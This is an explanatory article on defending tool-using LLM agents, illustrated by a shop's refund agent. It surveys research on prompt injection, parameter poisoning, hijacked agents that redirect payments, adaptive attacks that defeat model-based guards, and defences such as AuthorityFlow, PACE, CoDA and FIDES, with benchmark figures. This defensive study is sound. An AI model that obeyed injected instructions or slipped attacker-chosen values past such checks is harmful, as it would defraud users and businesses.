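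The repair, in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of LangChain's core package, adds the missing escape and restricts the loading function. By default, the function now rebuilds only objects on an approved list, no longer reads secrets from the application's environment, and blocks a type of template that can run code. These restrictions limit the damage if someone finds another gap in the escaping. OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025), published the same day, records a parallel flaw in LangChain's JavaScript version.

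### Stricter parsing

Möller and colleagues argue that developers of individual parsers can hardly solve the disagreements themselves, because the standard permits so many of them. They recommend a stricter specification such as I-JSON, a form of JSON that forbids repeated names. A parser that enforces it rejects an ambiguous call instead of interpreting it. Some existing software would stop working, but for a shop that issues refunds, an occasional failed call is a minor drawback.

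In *CBCL*, O'Connor (2026) designs a language for messages between agents. The language is deterministic context-free, meaning that a pushdown automaton can read it without choosing between two possible moves, so every message has exactly one parse tree. O'Connor used the proof checker Lean to show that the parser accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows. The design also includes a canonical serialisation, a single fixed way of writing each message, to deal with remaining differences in encoding.

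JSON is already simple enough to have an unambiguous grammar, but its parsers still disagree, mostly at a later step, when they turn the parse tree into values. For example, the grammar doesn't determine whether a repeated name should keep its first or last value. A stricter standard has to settle such questions too, or forbid the texts in which they arise. O'Connor also excludes the tools' behaviour from the proof.

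A decoding engine could help by generating only JSON that all common parsers interpret the same way. Schema writers can already do some of this by declaring every field, forbidding extra ones and using strings for long numbers. The consuming program would still need a strict parser.

### Parsing once and escaping at the point of use

If only one program parses a text, a second program can't interpret it differently. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend parsing each call once, including any JSON text inside its fields, and keeping only the fields in the approved schema. The program that carries out the call then receives only the parsed result, not the original text. If the result has to cross a network, the sender should seal it together with the call's identifier so that nobody can alter it on the way or attach it to another call.

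The shop's program could follow this advice with a few lines such as these, in simplified Python:

```python
call = parse_strictly(model_output, schema)
check_refund(call)
issue_refund(call)

database.execute(
    "UPDATE orders SET note = ? WHERE order_id = ?",
    [call.note, call.order_id],
)
page = staff_template.render(note=call.note)
```

The check and the refund use the same `call` object, so they can't get different amounts from it. The two question marks are parameters, and the template escapes the note for the page. Each step happens where the program has the information it needs.

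Escaping at the point of use still depends on the escaper interpreting the page correctly. *Producing HTML using string templates has always been the wrong solution* proposes avoiding text templates. The program would instead build the page as a tree of elements, much like the browser's parse tree, and a library would write the tree out as HTML. The tree would show whether each string was text or an attribute, so the library could escape it accordingly. React, a popular tool for building web pages, lets developers write pages in a similar way.

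Strings inside the tree can still contain other languages. For example, the HTML library treats a link's address as a string, but addresses have their own rules about ampersands. The essay suggests that the library should require an address object there and stop with an error if it receives a plain string, much as Google's SafeUrl type makes a value's intended use explicit. The library could still fail to recognise some attributes that contain addresses, but when it did recognise one, the developer would discover the mistake while writing the page.

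## Outputs that fit the schema and still do harm

Strict parsing makes every program read the shop's call the same way, and escaping keeps the note from being run as code. Neither stops a refund that a dishonest customer has talked the agent into. The call for that refund is a valid but harmful output, meaning that it fits its schema but does what an attacker wants when the shop's program carries it out.

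### Four ways to get a refund wrong

Suppose a customer paid 35 for a kettle under order A-20417, and the lid arrived cracked. The agent should refund 35 for that order.

| What the agent writes instead | Kind of failure | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| a call that breaks off after the 3 | malformed output | a strict parser |
| 35 for A-20471, with two digits swapped by accident | honest mistake | comparing the call with the complaint and the shop's records |
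| the right refund, with a working script in the note | code injection | escaping the note for the staff page |
| 500 for A-20471, an accomplice's order, because the email asked for it | valid but harmful output | checking that this customer may have this refund for this order |

The refund of 500 matches the schema in every field, but its correctly formatted order number belongs to the wrong order.

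An honest mistake can produce the same call as an attack, so you can't always tell them apart from the text alone. But an attacker chooses the value and can try again after a failure. For this reason, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that a failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable for text quality but not for irreversible actions.

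Ordinary mistakes are common enough to need their own check. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders, with a small menu and a known right answer for each order. The table gives the results for the runs in which the provider enforced a schema. An unsafe acceptance means taking an order that the restaurant should have refused or queried.

| Model | Fits the schema | Entirely correct | Unsafe acceptance |
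|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

In one case, a customer asked for no dairy and then for cheese sauce on the fries, and Qwen3 accepted the order. The scoring is strict, since one wrong detail makes the whole order a failure, and three of the models are small. Still, enforcing the schema made little difference to correctness. GPT-OSS got 83.0% of orders right with the schema only in the prompt, and the gap between the two modes was small enough to be due to chance. Enforcement did reduce unsafe acceptances in the two smallest models, by three to five percentage points.

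*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same for tool calls. When a model already wrote valid calls, enforcing the schema did not change the share that were correct (a difference of 0.0 points). *The Constraint Tax* recommends that developers keep a separate count of outputs that are valid but wrong, because these pass every parser and validator.

### Why the text of a call doesn't settle it

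The call to refund 35 for order A-20417 contains the same characters whether the refund is right or wrong. The refund is right if the kettle's owner has reported a cracked lid, but wrong if a stranger copied the order number from a discarded parcel or if the shop already refunded the order yesterday.

Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed up For*, give a notation that makes the difficulty plain. They write C(S, c) for the set of outputs that comply with a security policy S in a context c, where the context includes the user's request and everything the tools have returned. A fixed grammar has one language, L, whatever the context. Suppose that a call *y* is acceptable in one context and harmful in another:

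*y* ∈ C(S, c₁) and *y* ∉ C(S, c₂).

No choice of L works in both c₁ and c₂, because including *y* permits the harm in c₂, while excluding it prevents the shop from paying a refund that it owes in c₁.

For the shop, the relevant context is who asked, whose order it is and where each value came from. The same amount can be right or wrong depending on its source. If the shop's records show that a customer paid 500 for a coffee machine, then 500 is a sensible refund. If the only evidence is a sentence in the customer's email, the agent has let the customer set the refund.

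### Hijacked agents write valid calls

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents that use tools against prompt injection. The agent works on an ordinary task, such as summarising messages, while one of the tools returns text that contains an attacker's instruction. *SecOPD* (2026) describes a recent version with 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal: 560 in an office workspace, 144 in banking, 140 in travel and 105 in the chat program Slack. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, and how often it achieves the attacker's goal.

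When the attacker's goal requires a tool call, the attack can succeed only if the tool accepts the call. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), 609 of the 949 pairs have a goal of this kind. In an example Cardei and colleagues give from the banking tasks, a user asks the agent to update an address from a landlord's letter, and the hijacked agent does so but also changes who receives a recurring payment. It makes that change with the bank's ordinary tool, putting a transaction number and an account number in the fields meant for them. A mask that enforced the tool's schema would have allowed the call.

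Attack success rates vary too much for a single figure to describe current agents. In the original 2024 results, which *CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints, attacks succeeded 47.69% of the time against GPT-4o. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured between 48% and 100% on three recent models, counting only the most successful of three kinds of attack. But *GRAD* (2026) recorded one success in 70 attacks on DeepSeek Flash, while *PACE* recorded a 99.84% success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Differences in the attacks, the prompts and the choice of tasks could all contribute, but the two papers don't report enough of the same details to show which matters most.

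A model can obey an attacker even when the measured attack success rate is zero. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two 2026 models on banking tasks, with 20 pairs for each condition, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. With a gateway checking their tool calls, the same models still issued seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. The gateway blocked all seven. *Bounded Agents* cites a much larger test of 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which every model complied with some attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

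### Parameter poisoning

Many defences look for a call that the user's task doesn't need, such as a password change during a request to pay the rent. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) study what they call parameter poisoning, which involves no unneeded call. The agent makes the call the user wanted, but an attacker determines one of its arguments, such as the recipient, amount or location. For example, when the user asks to pay the landlord, the agent sends the money to an account number from the attacker's text, even though the bank's protected record of the landlord's account hasn't changed.

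The attacker in their threat model can write or alter content that the agent will read, such as an email, a review or a note on a transaction. The attacker may know the task and the tools' definitions, but can't change the user's request, the developer's instructions, the tools or any protected record. An attack succeeds if the attacker's text causes the value the attacker intended to appear in a tool call that runs.

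FactAuthBench extends AgentDojo to measure this, with 144 paired cases across the same four settings. Each pair runs the same user task with and without attacker-controlled content, so any difference comes from that content. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 93.06% of cases against Qwen3.6-27B and 57.64% against GPT-4o.

### How AuthorityFlow checks a value

Their defence, AuthorityFlow, decides whether a source has the authority to determine a particular argument in the current task. It works in three stages.

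1. **Construct the authority.** AuthorityFlow divides what the tools return into spans, each with one origin and one set of people who can change it. Every span gets a basic rating of high, low or unknown, and text that merely describes itself as official doesn't gain a higher one. From the user's request and the tool definitions, AuthorityFlow then works out which span may support which fact, and freezes the result before it examines any argument.
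2. **Trace the support.** For each argument in a proposed call, it lists the facts that the value depends on, including intermediate ones. It then finds the evidence for each fact and records which span the evidence came from.
3. **Verify the argument.** A fact *f* passes if its evidence *E* supports it and every source of that evidence has authority over it:

V(*f*) = S(*E*, *f*) ∧ Auth(*E*, *f*).

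An argument passes if all its facts do, and the call runs only if every critical argument passes.

In the shop, the customer's email could be an authority on which order the complaint is about, but only the order record could establish what the customer paid. A refund of 500 based on the email would pass the test of support, because the email mentions 500, but fail the test of authority.

The table compares AuthorityFlow with some of the other defences that Wang and colleagues ran on Qwen3.6-27B. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it. DRIFT derives constraints on arguments and checks the agent's actions against them. CaMeL extracts a plan from the trusted request and applies policies to the data that moves through that plan.

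| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.28% | 3.47% | 93.06% |
| Spotlighting | 92.36% | 25.69% | 69.44% |
| DRIFT | 86.11% | 44.44% | 39.58% |
| CaMeL | 43.75% | 29.17% | 0.69% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.64% | 27.08% | 9.03% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 84.72% | 58.33% | 9.03% |

AuthorityFlow let through 13 of the 144 attacks, and the agent completed 11 fewer ordinary tasks than the 130 it completed undefended. CaMeL stopped all but one attack, but the agent finished fewer than half of its ordinary tasks. A bank might accept that limitation for large transfers, though probably not for everything. Without repair, AuthorityFlow blocks a poisoned call, which is why the agent completed so few tasks under attack. With repair, another step proposes a replacement value, which must pass the same verification.

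Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Attacks succeeded 62.50% of the time without the test of authority and 28.47% of the time without the test of support. When they gave each source one fixed level of trust for all purposes, security hardly changed, but the agent completed only 59.72% of its ordinary tasks. A fixed level works badly for a source such as an email that is trusted to name an order but not a price.

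AuthorityFlow depends on a second language model to judge the evidence. When Llama 3.3 70B did this job instead of Qwen, attacks succeeded 24.31% of the time and the agent completed 62.50% of its ordinary tasks. The paper lists the checking model's resistance to adversarial reasoning as future work.

Knowing where a value came from also doesn't prove that the value is right. If the shop lets the email decide which order is at issue, a customer can name somebody else's order, and AuthorityFlow would accept it unless it also checked who owns the order.

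### Writing a schema for each request

A defender of constrained decoding can reply that the shop's schema is too loose. Nothing forces the shop to use the same schema for every customer. Its program could look up the orders of the customer who wrote in and build a schema that allows only those:

```json
"order_id": {
  "enum": ["A-20417", "A-19882", "none of these"]
}
```

The model then can't write the accomplice's order number, however persuasive the email is. The program could also give each order its own branch of the schema with its own maximum, so that a refund for A-20417 can't exceed 35. Even an attacker who fully controlled the model could then get at most an undeserved refund of 35 for the kettle, instead of 500.

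This is an improvement, and it answers the argument about L, because the grammar now changes with the context. But the protection comes from the lookup, in which the shop's program decides which orders this customer may act on before the model writes a token. The schema passes that decision to the decoder, but the program could equally check the finished call against the same list. The schema is now an authorization rule, a rule about who may do what, and it is only as reliable as the information used to build it. If the program identifies customers by the name at the bottom of an email, an attacker can sign as somebody else, and the program will build a schema that lists the victim's orders.

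*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) applies the idea fully to web requests. A program packs the access policy, the request and the session state into a 75-byte block, and a generated parser accepts the block only if the policy permits the request. An automated prover checks that the parser enforces each rule correctly. A parser can therefore make access decisions once its input contains everything they depend on. The proof doesn't cover the step that fills in the block, so somebody has to review that step by hand.

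Cardei and colleagues built CoDA, a system that puts authorization into an agent's decoder. It uses diffusion language models, which draft a whole output and revise it over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. In each round, CoDA finds the tool names and sensitive arguments in the draft and rules out any value that the current task's policy doesn't permit. If a user asks the agent to send a report to Alice, only "Alice" can appear as the recipient.

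Cardei and colleagues attacked CoDA with a search program that rewrote its injected text after each failure, up to 100 times per scenario. No attack succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four settings when people had written and refined the policies. When a language model wrote each policy from the user's instruction alone, the attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and none of the others. A set of 97 model-written policies cost between $0.77 and $3.86, depending on the model, and each policy took between five and nine seconds to generate. Cardei and colleagues regard the hand-made policies as an upper limit on quality, since they had refined some of them after seeing test results.

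CoDA's banking rule for arguments accepts values stated in the user's instruction and also checks named recipients against account records. It can't handle a value that the agent must first find in a file or a tool's output, and if it can't derive any permitted values, the restriction switches off. That would be a problem for the shop, because the order number arrives in an untrusted email. The shop would have to supply the permitted orders from its database, as in the schema above.

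Listing the permitted values can also exclude the right answer, as happened when the shop's schema had no way to decline. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) observes that restricting an agent to a list of tool names prevents malformed calls but also tends to stop it from calling no tool. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found both effects. On one benchmark, such a list raised a small model's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1% by removing format errors. On another, a different small model's reliability fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the list led it to pick a tool when none was suitable. The shop's list therefore needs its last entry, because without it a customer who mistyped an order number might receive a refund for whichever of their other orders the model chose.

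### Rules on arguments

The shop can also check the finished call. The `check_refund` step in the earlier code could contain rules like these:

```python
def check_refund(call, customer):
    order = orders.find(call.order_id)
    if order is None or order.customer_id != customer.id:
        return "reject"
    if call.amount > order.paid - order.refunded:
        return "reject"
    if call.amount > 50:
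        return "ask staff"
    return "allow"
```

These rules use the same records as the per-request schema, but they run just before the shop sends the money, so they account for even a refund sent a minute earlier. They also work with any model provider. The `customer` value has to come from something the shop has verified, such as a login. A shop that accepts complaints by email would have to add that verification, for instance by sending the customer a link to confirm the request.

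Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on authorization for agents, recommend making the decision at this moment, separately for every call. They want the check to use both a record of who gave authority to whom and a record of where each piece of information came from. The shop's rules use only the first kind. The review gives the example of an email tool whose arguments all have the right types, while the body of the message contains customer data from a different task. Detecting this requires tracing where the text came from, because checking types and ranges can't reveal it.

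The review also recommends that an agent lose its permission to change anything right after it reads untrusted content, until a further check restores that permission. This would affect nearly every call for a support agent, because its job is to read complaints from strangers.

Rules block some legitimate actions. In the *aiAuthZ* test, a strict list of approved payees reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it stopped a legitimate payment to a new payee. Neither model had fallen for the attacks, so the list brought no measured gain in security. *Bounded Agents* measured a loss of 13.9 percentage points across AgentDojo's 949 pairs when it enforced all its rules and refused every action that needed approval. The loss was 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of those actions.

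Approval requests can also fail, if staff agree to everything. Surapani and colleagues suggest showing the person approving the operation, its arguments and the sources that influenced it, and offering choices such as editing an argument. They also list limiting the combined effect of many calls as one of the main unsolved problems. The shop's rules keep a running total for each order, but an attacker with forty small orders could still collect forty undeserved refunds of less than 50.

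### Capabilities from the user's request

PACE combines both kinds of record. Before the agent acts, PACE turns the user's authenticated request into a capability, a grant that specifies the purpose, resources, permitted arguments, budget and expiry date. It derives the grant only from that request, so nothing the model writes later can create or widen a grant.

When the agent proposes a call, PACE freezes the arguments, looks up each one in its record of earlier values to find where it came from, and then runs two checks.

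- **Path confinement** looks for a recorded path from an untrusted or protected value to an unsafe effect, and cuts it, usually by blocking the call.
- **Effect verification** works out what the call would do and tests nine conditions. For example, the grant must cover the effect, the budget must allow it, and the request must still be current.

The paper gives these results for AgentDojo, using the most successful kind of attack on each model:

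| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With PACE | Tasks completed, no defence | With PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.0% | 62.59% | 59.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.84% | 5.09% | 75.68% | 75.25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% | 8.11% | 73.77% | 72.05% |

These losses of usefulness are small, but they may be larger for other mixes of tasks. On a selection of 198 AgentDojo cases, PACE reduced the share of tasks completed from 76.8% to 67.2%. On 60 cases from AgentDyn, a related benchmark, it halved the share, from 66.7% to 33.3%. On the AgentDojo cases, either of its two checks alone cut successful attacks from 37.4% to zero, but the agent completed 64.6% of its tasks with effect verification alone and only 13.6% with path confinement alone. Path confinement prevents most tasks because it blocks every path from untrusted text, and nearly everything an agent does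 depends on something it has read.

The strongest proofs don't cover the version tested in these experiments. They require that the final call keep every cut and pass a last check, but the tested version can restore a call that path confinement blocked, if effect verification approves it, and can apply certain repairs without checking the result again. The paper gives no figures for the delay that PACE adds.

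In the same paper, Li and colleagues audited 629 pairs from AgentDojo to see whether the attacker's call would exceed the authority in the user's request. It would in 375 pairs (59.6%), but in the other 254, the authority check alone would let the attacker's call through. The share of calls that exceeded the request's authority was lowest in Slack (39 of 105), followed by banking (60 of 144). The banking share may be low because many users ask for a payment and the attacker wants one too.

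Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive search against PACE, with up to 50 attempts per target. It succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without a defence and on none with PACE. However, all 30 targets lay outside the request's authority, and none came from banking. The result is good evidence that PACE works against attackers who want something the user never asked for, but it provides little evidence about parameter poisoning.

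PACE treats the person making the request as trusted, but in the shop that person may be the attacker, so the shop would have to base its grants on its own records and refund policy instead of customers' emails. PACE's provenance checks detect copies and some encodings of a protected value, but they miss values that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. This is one reason to limit how much text can pass from one model to another.

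### Asking another model

A developer could instead ask a second language model whether each call makes sense. The model can apply requirements that nobody has written down as rules. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks up share prices and expects a ticker such as AAPL. "Apple Inc." is a valid string but not a ticker. Gecko uses rules to check the form of each argument and a helper model to check its meaning. The rules caught every error of form. The helper caught between 63% and 71% of errors of meaning, depending on the model, and accepted all the correct arguments.

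Nobody was trying to deceive the helper in that test. A model that checks the shop's refunds has to read the complaint to judge whether the refund fits it, and the attacker writes the complaint. Cardei and colleagues tested a model-based guard that received its policy as a prompt, and their adaptive attacks got past it in some scenarios in three of the four AgentDojo settings. They also cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences tested.

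Even without adaptive attacks, guards differ greatly in how much they reduce the agent's ability to complete tasks. *CT0* (2026) tested several guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks, each with two fixed attacks. Without a guard, 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when there was no attack. One model-based guard reduced successful attacks to four but completed tasks to 13. With another, two attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. A fixed rule that searched the text for patterns blocked every attack, but the agent completed its task in only 18 of the 64 runs with an attack, compared with 42 without a guard.

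*Kairos* (2026) reports a similar contrast for GPT-4.1. A model trained to detect prompt injection cut the rate of successful attacks from 47.0% to 9.5%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 82.7% to 40.1%. Kairos, which enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the system, cut successful attacks to 2.7%, with 85.1% of ordinary tasks completed. Kairos also consults a model, so this isn't simply a comparison of models with rules.

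Surapani and colleagues propose using fixed rules to enforce the limits that must always hold, and an estimate of risk to decide which of the remaining actions need a person's approval. The shop's database records who owns the order and how much they paid, but not whether the lid was cracked. A model can estimate how likely it is from the complaint that the lid was cracked. The shop can use that estimate to send doubtful cases to staff, but it shouldn't use it to raise the limit on what the agent may refund.

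## Using narrow types to limit what untrusted text can convey

The only evidence of a cracked lid is in the complaint, so a model has to read the complaint. Escaping can't make it safe to read, because current models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data in a prompt.

The shop can instead keep the complaint away from the model that issues refunds. A second model reads it and passes on only a few simple facts, such as a yes or no on whether the item arrived damaged. Constrained decoding comes closest to a security boundary in this role, because the schema prevents an attacker from passing a sentence to the model that issues refunds.

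### Hiding results in variables

The idea of splitting the work comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and can call none, and the design assumes that an attacker may control everything it writes. Between them sits a controller, which is ordinary software. A request to summarise the latest email runs like this:

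1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model sees only the names of the variables, so nothing in the email can instruct it. But the attacker may still have written the summary, and Willison warns that they could use it to persuade the user to copy private data into a malicious website. He called the solution "pretty bad", partly because it makes an assistant so complicated to build that a developer may mistakenly let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

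Variables don't protect the tools that receive them, either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a quarantined model that finds an email address in an untrusted text. The privileged model then sends a message to whatever address the variable holds, and whoever wrote the text may have chosen it. Willison wrote in 2025 that CaMeL, one of the defences in the parameter-poisoning test, fixed a flaw in the original design.

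### Tasks that depend on the text

Some tasks are impossible if the privileged model never learns anything from the text. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data is. Forwarding three emails to a colleague is data independent, and so is forwarding a summary of them. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting is data dependent, because the right tool calls depend on what the emails contain.

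Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo this way. Only 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks were data dependent, compared with 43.8% in banking and 42.9% in Slack. The shop's agent also has a data-dependent task, since it has to choose between a refund and a replacement after somebody has read the complaint.

Willison allowed one exception, when the quarantined model sorts a text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the reply is one of those categories and pass it on.

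### Four types in place of text

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, turn that exception into a general method. The quarantined model may send the privileged model a *handoff*, a collection of fields that each have one of four types:

- an integer
- a floating-point number, which may have a fractional part
- a Boolean, which is true or false
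- an enum, which is one choice from a finite list of strings that the developer has vetted

Jacob and colleagues bar free text because it can hold an instruction that the privileged model might follow. Numbers and Booleans contain no words, and an enum contains only words the developer chose. If the quarantined model has to supply text, such as a meeting description, the text stays in a hidden variable.

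A handoff may contain arrays, but only up to a small maximum length, because a long list of harmless values could spell out a message, for example with each number standing for a letter. A single integer could also carry a message, because the definition allows any whole number and one with hundreds of digits can encode a sentence. A developer who follows the method should therefore give every number a range, as Jacob and colleagues do for their shopping agent.

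The provider's structured output enforces the handoff's schema. A response can still end early or turn into a plain-text refusal, so the controller has to discard anything that doesn't parse. Forwarding a refusal, even just for information, would give the privileged model the free text that the design forbids.

### Shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without the defence.

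The shopping agent looks for a product that matches a user's request. Attackers can write product reviews, so the quarantined model reads each review separately and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. A poisoned review can change only its own two scores, and one extreme score among several barely moves the median.

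The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. In the attack, the other person tries to get the agent to send private details from the user's calendar. The quarantined model turns that person's messages into a list of time slots, each an enum value, and the privileged agent compares the slots with the calendar. A separate model, which never reads the incoming email, writes the reply.

Fixing bugs needs a much larger handoff. The quarantined agent reads a bug report and explores the code, then returns one of 52 bug categories, an estimate of how complex the repair will be, and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each place has a file number, first and last line numbers, and one of eight roles. The controller uses the file number to look up the file's name in a list it made beforehand. A planning agent that has seen only the handoff writes three possible plans. A judge that has read the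 bug report compares them and returns the number of the best one, and the privileged agent carries out that plan.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

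The defence didn't measurably reduce the agent's success in shopping and scheduling, where a few numbers or time slots hold nearly everything it needs. In bug fixing, the agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the bug reports, whose plain-language explanations help with the repair but don't fit into a schema of a category and some line numbers. They arrived at this schema only after considerable testing on a separate set of bugs, so a developer can't expect to write a good one at the first attempt.

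### Labels for trust and secrecy

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft reach a similar design through information-flow control, a branch of computer security that tracks where data came from and where it may go. Their system, FIDES, is a planner, the part of an agent that decides each next step.

Every value in FIDES carries a trust label, either trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label, either public or secret. When the agent combines two values, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. A reply based on the shop's order record (trusted and secret) and a customer's email (untrusted and public) is therefore untrusted and secret. A secrecy label can also be a list of the people who may read the value. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dee another, only Ben and Cem may read a text based on both.

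FIDES gives a model's output the most restrictive labels of everything in its conversation, because it doesn't track which parts influenced the output. One untrusted email would therefore make every later tool call untrusted. FIDES avoids this by moving a value into a variable whenever it would make the conversation's labels more restrictive. Unlike Willison's design, it leaves everything else visible, so the planner might see a bank transaction's date and amount but not the message a stranger attached to it.

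Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. One basic policy allows an action with consequences only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it. A developer can set different rules for each argument, for instance by requiring a message's recipient to be trusted but accepting an untrusted body.

FIDES can add a value's type to its label. The types form an order,

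bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string,

according to their information capacity, the amount that a value of each type can convey. If the quarantined model answers a yes-or-no question about an untrusted email, the answer is still untrusted, but its label also records that it is a Boolean. A policy may then accept an untrusted Boolean in a decision for which it would reject an untrusted string.

In Costa and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model first outputs only yes or no, depending on whether any email requests a meeting, and the planner reads this output. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker who controls the emails can decide whether the agent creates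 an event and what it contains, but can't make the planner do anything else.

### How much each field can carry

A field with *n* possible values has a capacity of log₂ *n* bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The fields in the shop's tool call have very different capacities.

| Field | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| action: refund, replace or close | 3 | 1.6 |
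| amount: a whole number from 0 to 500 | 501 | 9.0 |
| order number: any letter, a hyphen and five digits | 2,600,000 | 21.3 |
| order number: one of the customer's two orders, or neither | 3 | 1.6 |
| note: 200 characters, each one of 95 on an ordinary keyboard | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 |

The note can hold about 35 words, which is enough for a new instruction. The action and the amount together carry less than 11 bits, and none of their 1,503 combinations is a sentence. Without a mask to enforce these two fields, the quarantined model could put a paragraph where the privileged model expects a number.

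Capacity is a poor measure of harm, though. The amount carries only nine bits but can cost the shop 500. The note carries almost 150 times as much information, but it won't cause the program to pay anyone if the shop only displays it to staff after escaping it.

A developer also has to limit the number of answers, as well as the size of each, because their capacities add up. If the privileged model can keep sending queries, 1,314 yes-or-no answers can carry as much information as the note.

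### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. The table gives the GPT-4o results. The basic planner reads everything directly. The task-completion figures come from runs without an attack.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
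| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues read and judged to be harmless or wrongly scored. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, all in Slack.

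Without policy checks, the planner let 21 attacks through, because it could open a variable and read the untrusted text inside. With the checks on, it could still open the variable, but the policy then blocked the harmful call. Hiding the text mainly preserved usefulness. When both planners had policy checks, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner, by about eight percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, which used the variables more skilfully.

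The test has two limits. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear. They also tested the planner without constrained decoding, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. The results support labels and policy checks, but they provide no evidence on whether it is safe to accept a Boolean from untrusted text. The case studies by Jacob and colleagues are a better test of that.

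### What one bit can do

Jacob and colleagues claim that their four types can't contain an injected command. The claim is convincing with ranges on the numbers and limits on the arrays. An attacker can't, for example, use the answer "yes" to ask for a password change.

But suppose the shop's quarantined model only answers whether the item arrived damaged, and the shop's program refunds the full price whenever the answer is yes. An attacker who gets the model to answer yes needs only that one bit to get the refund, not a new instruction, because the developer has already written the code that issues it.

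Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from their threat model. They define prompt injection as input that makes a model depart from its task, and treat false or misleading data as a separate problem, though they acknowledge in their limitations that it can do harm. Their measurements follow this definition. In the bug-fixing study, an attack succeeded if the agent created an extra file that the attacker had asked for. A report that sent the agent to the wrong part of the code would have counted as a failed repair at most. The 0% in the table means that the agent carried out no injected commands, but it does not show how easily an attacker could mislead the agent.

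Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe more fully what an attacker can still do. In one of their designs, a separate model reads each file on a computer and returns a Boolean for whether it is an invoice, and another model emails the invoices to the accounts department. Text in a malicious file can make the first model classify it as an invoice. In a similar system for screening job applicants, text in a CV can raise that applicant's score or lead the model to report too many years of experience, but it can't lower anybody else's score. Text in a product review can lead to top marks for that product in every category.

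They point out that an attacker could often achieve the same thing without prompt injection, by submitting a real invoice or writing a glowing review. This is a good argument for accepting narrow types in many applications. Shops already accept the risk that a customer will lie to a clerk about a damaged kettle. However, a clerk who reads the whole complaint might notice that the story makes no sense. A program that receives only "damaged: yes" cannot make that check, because the schema has removed the suspicious wording along with the instructions.

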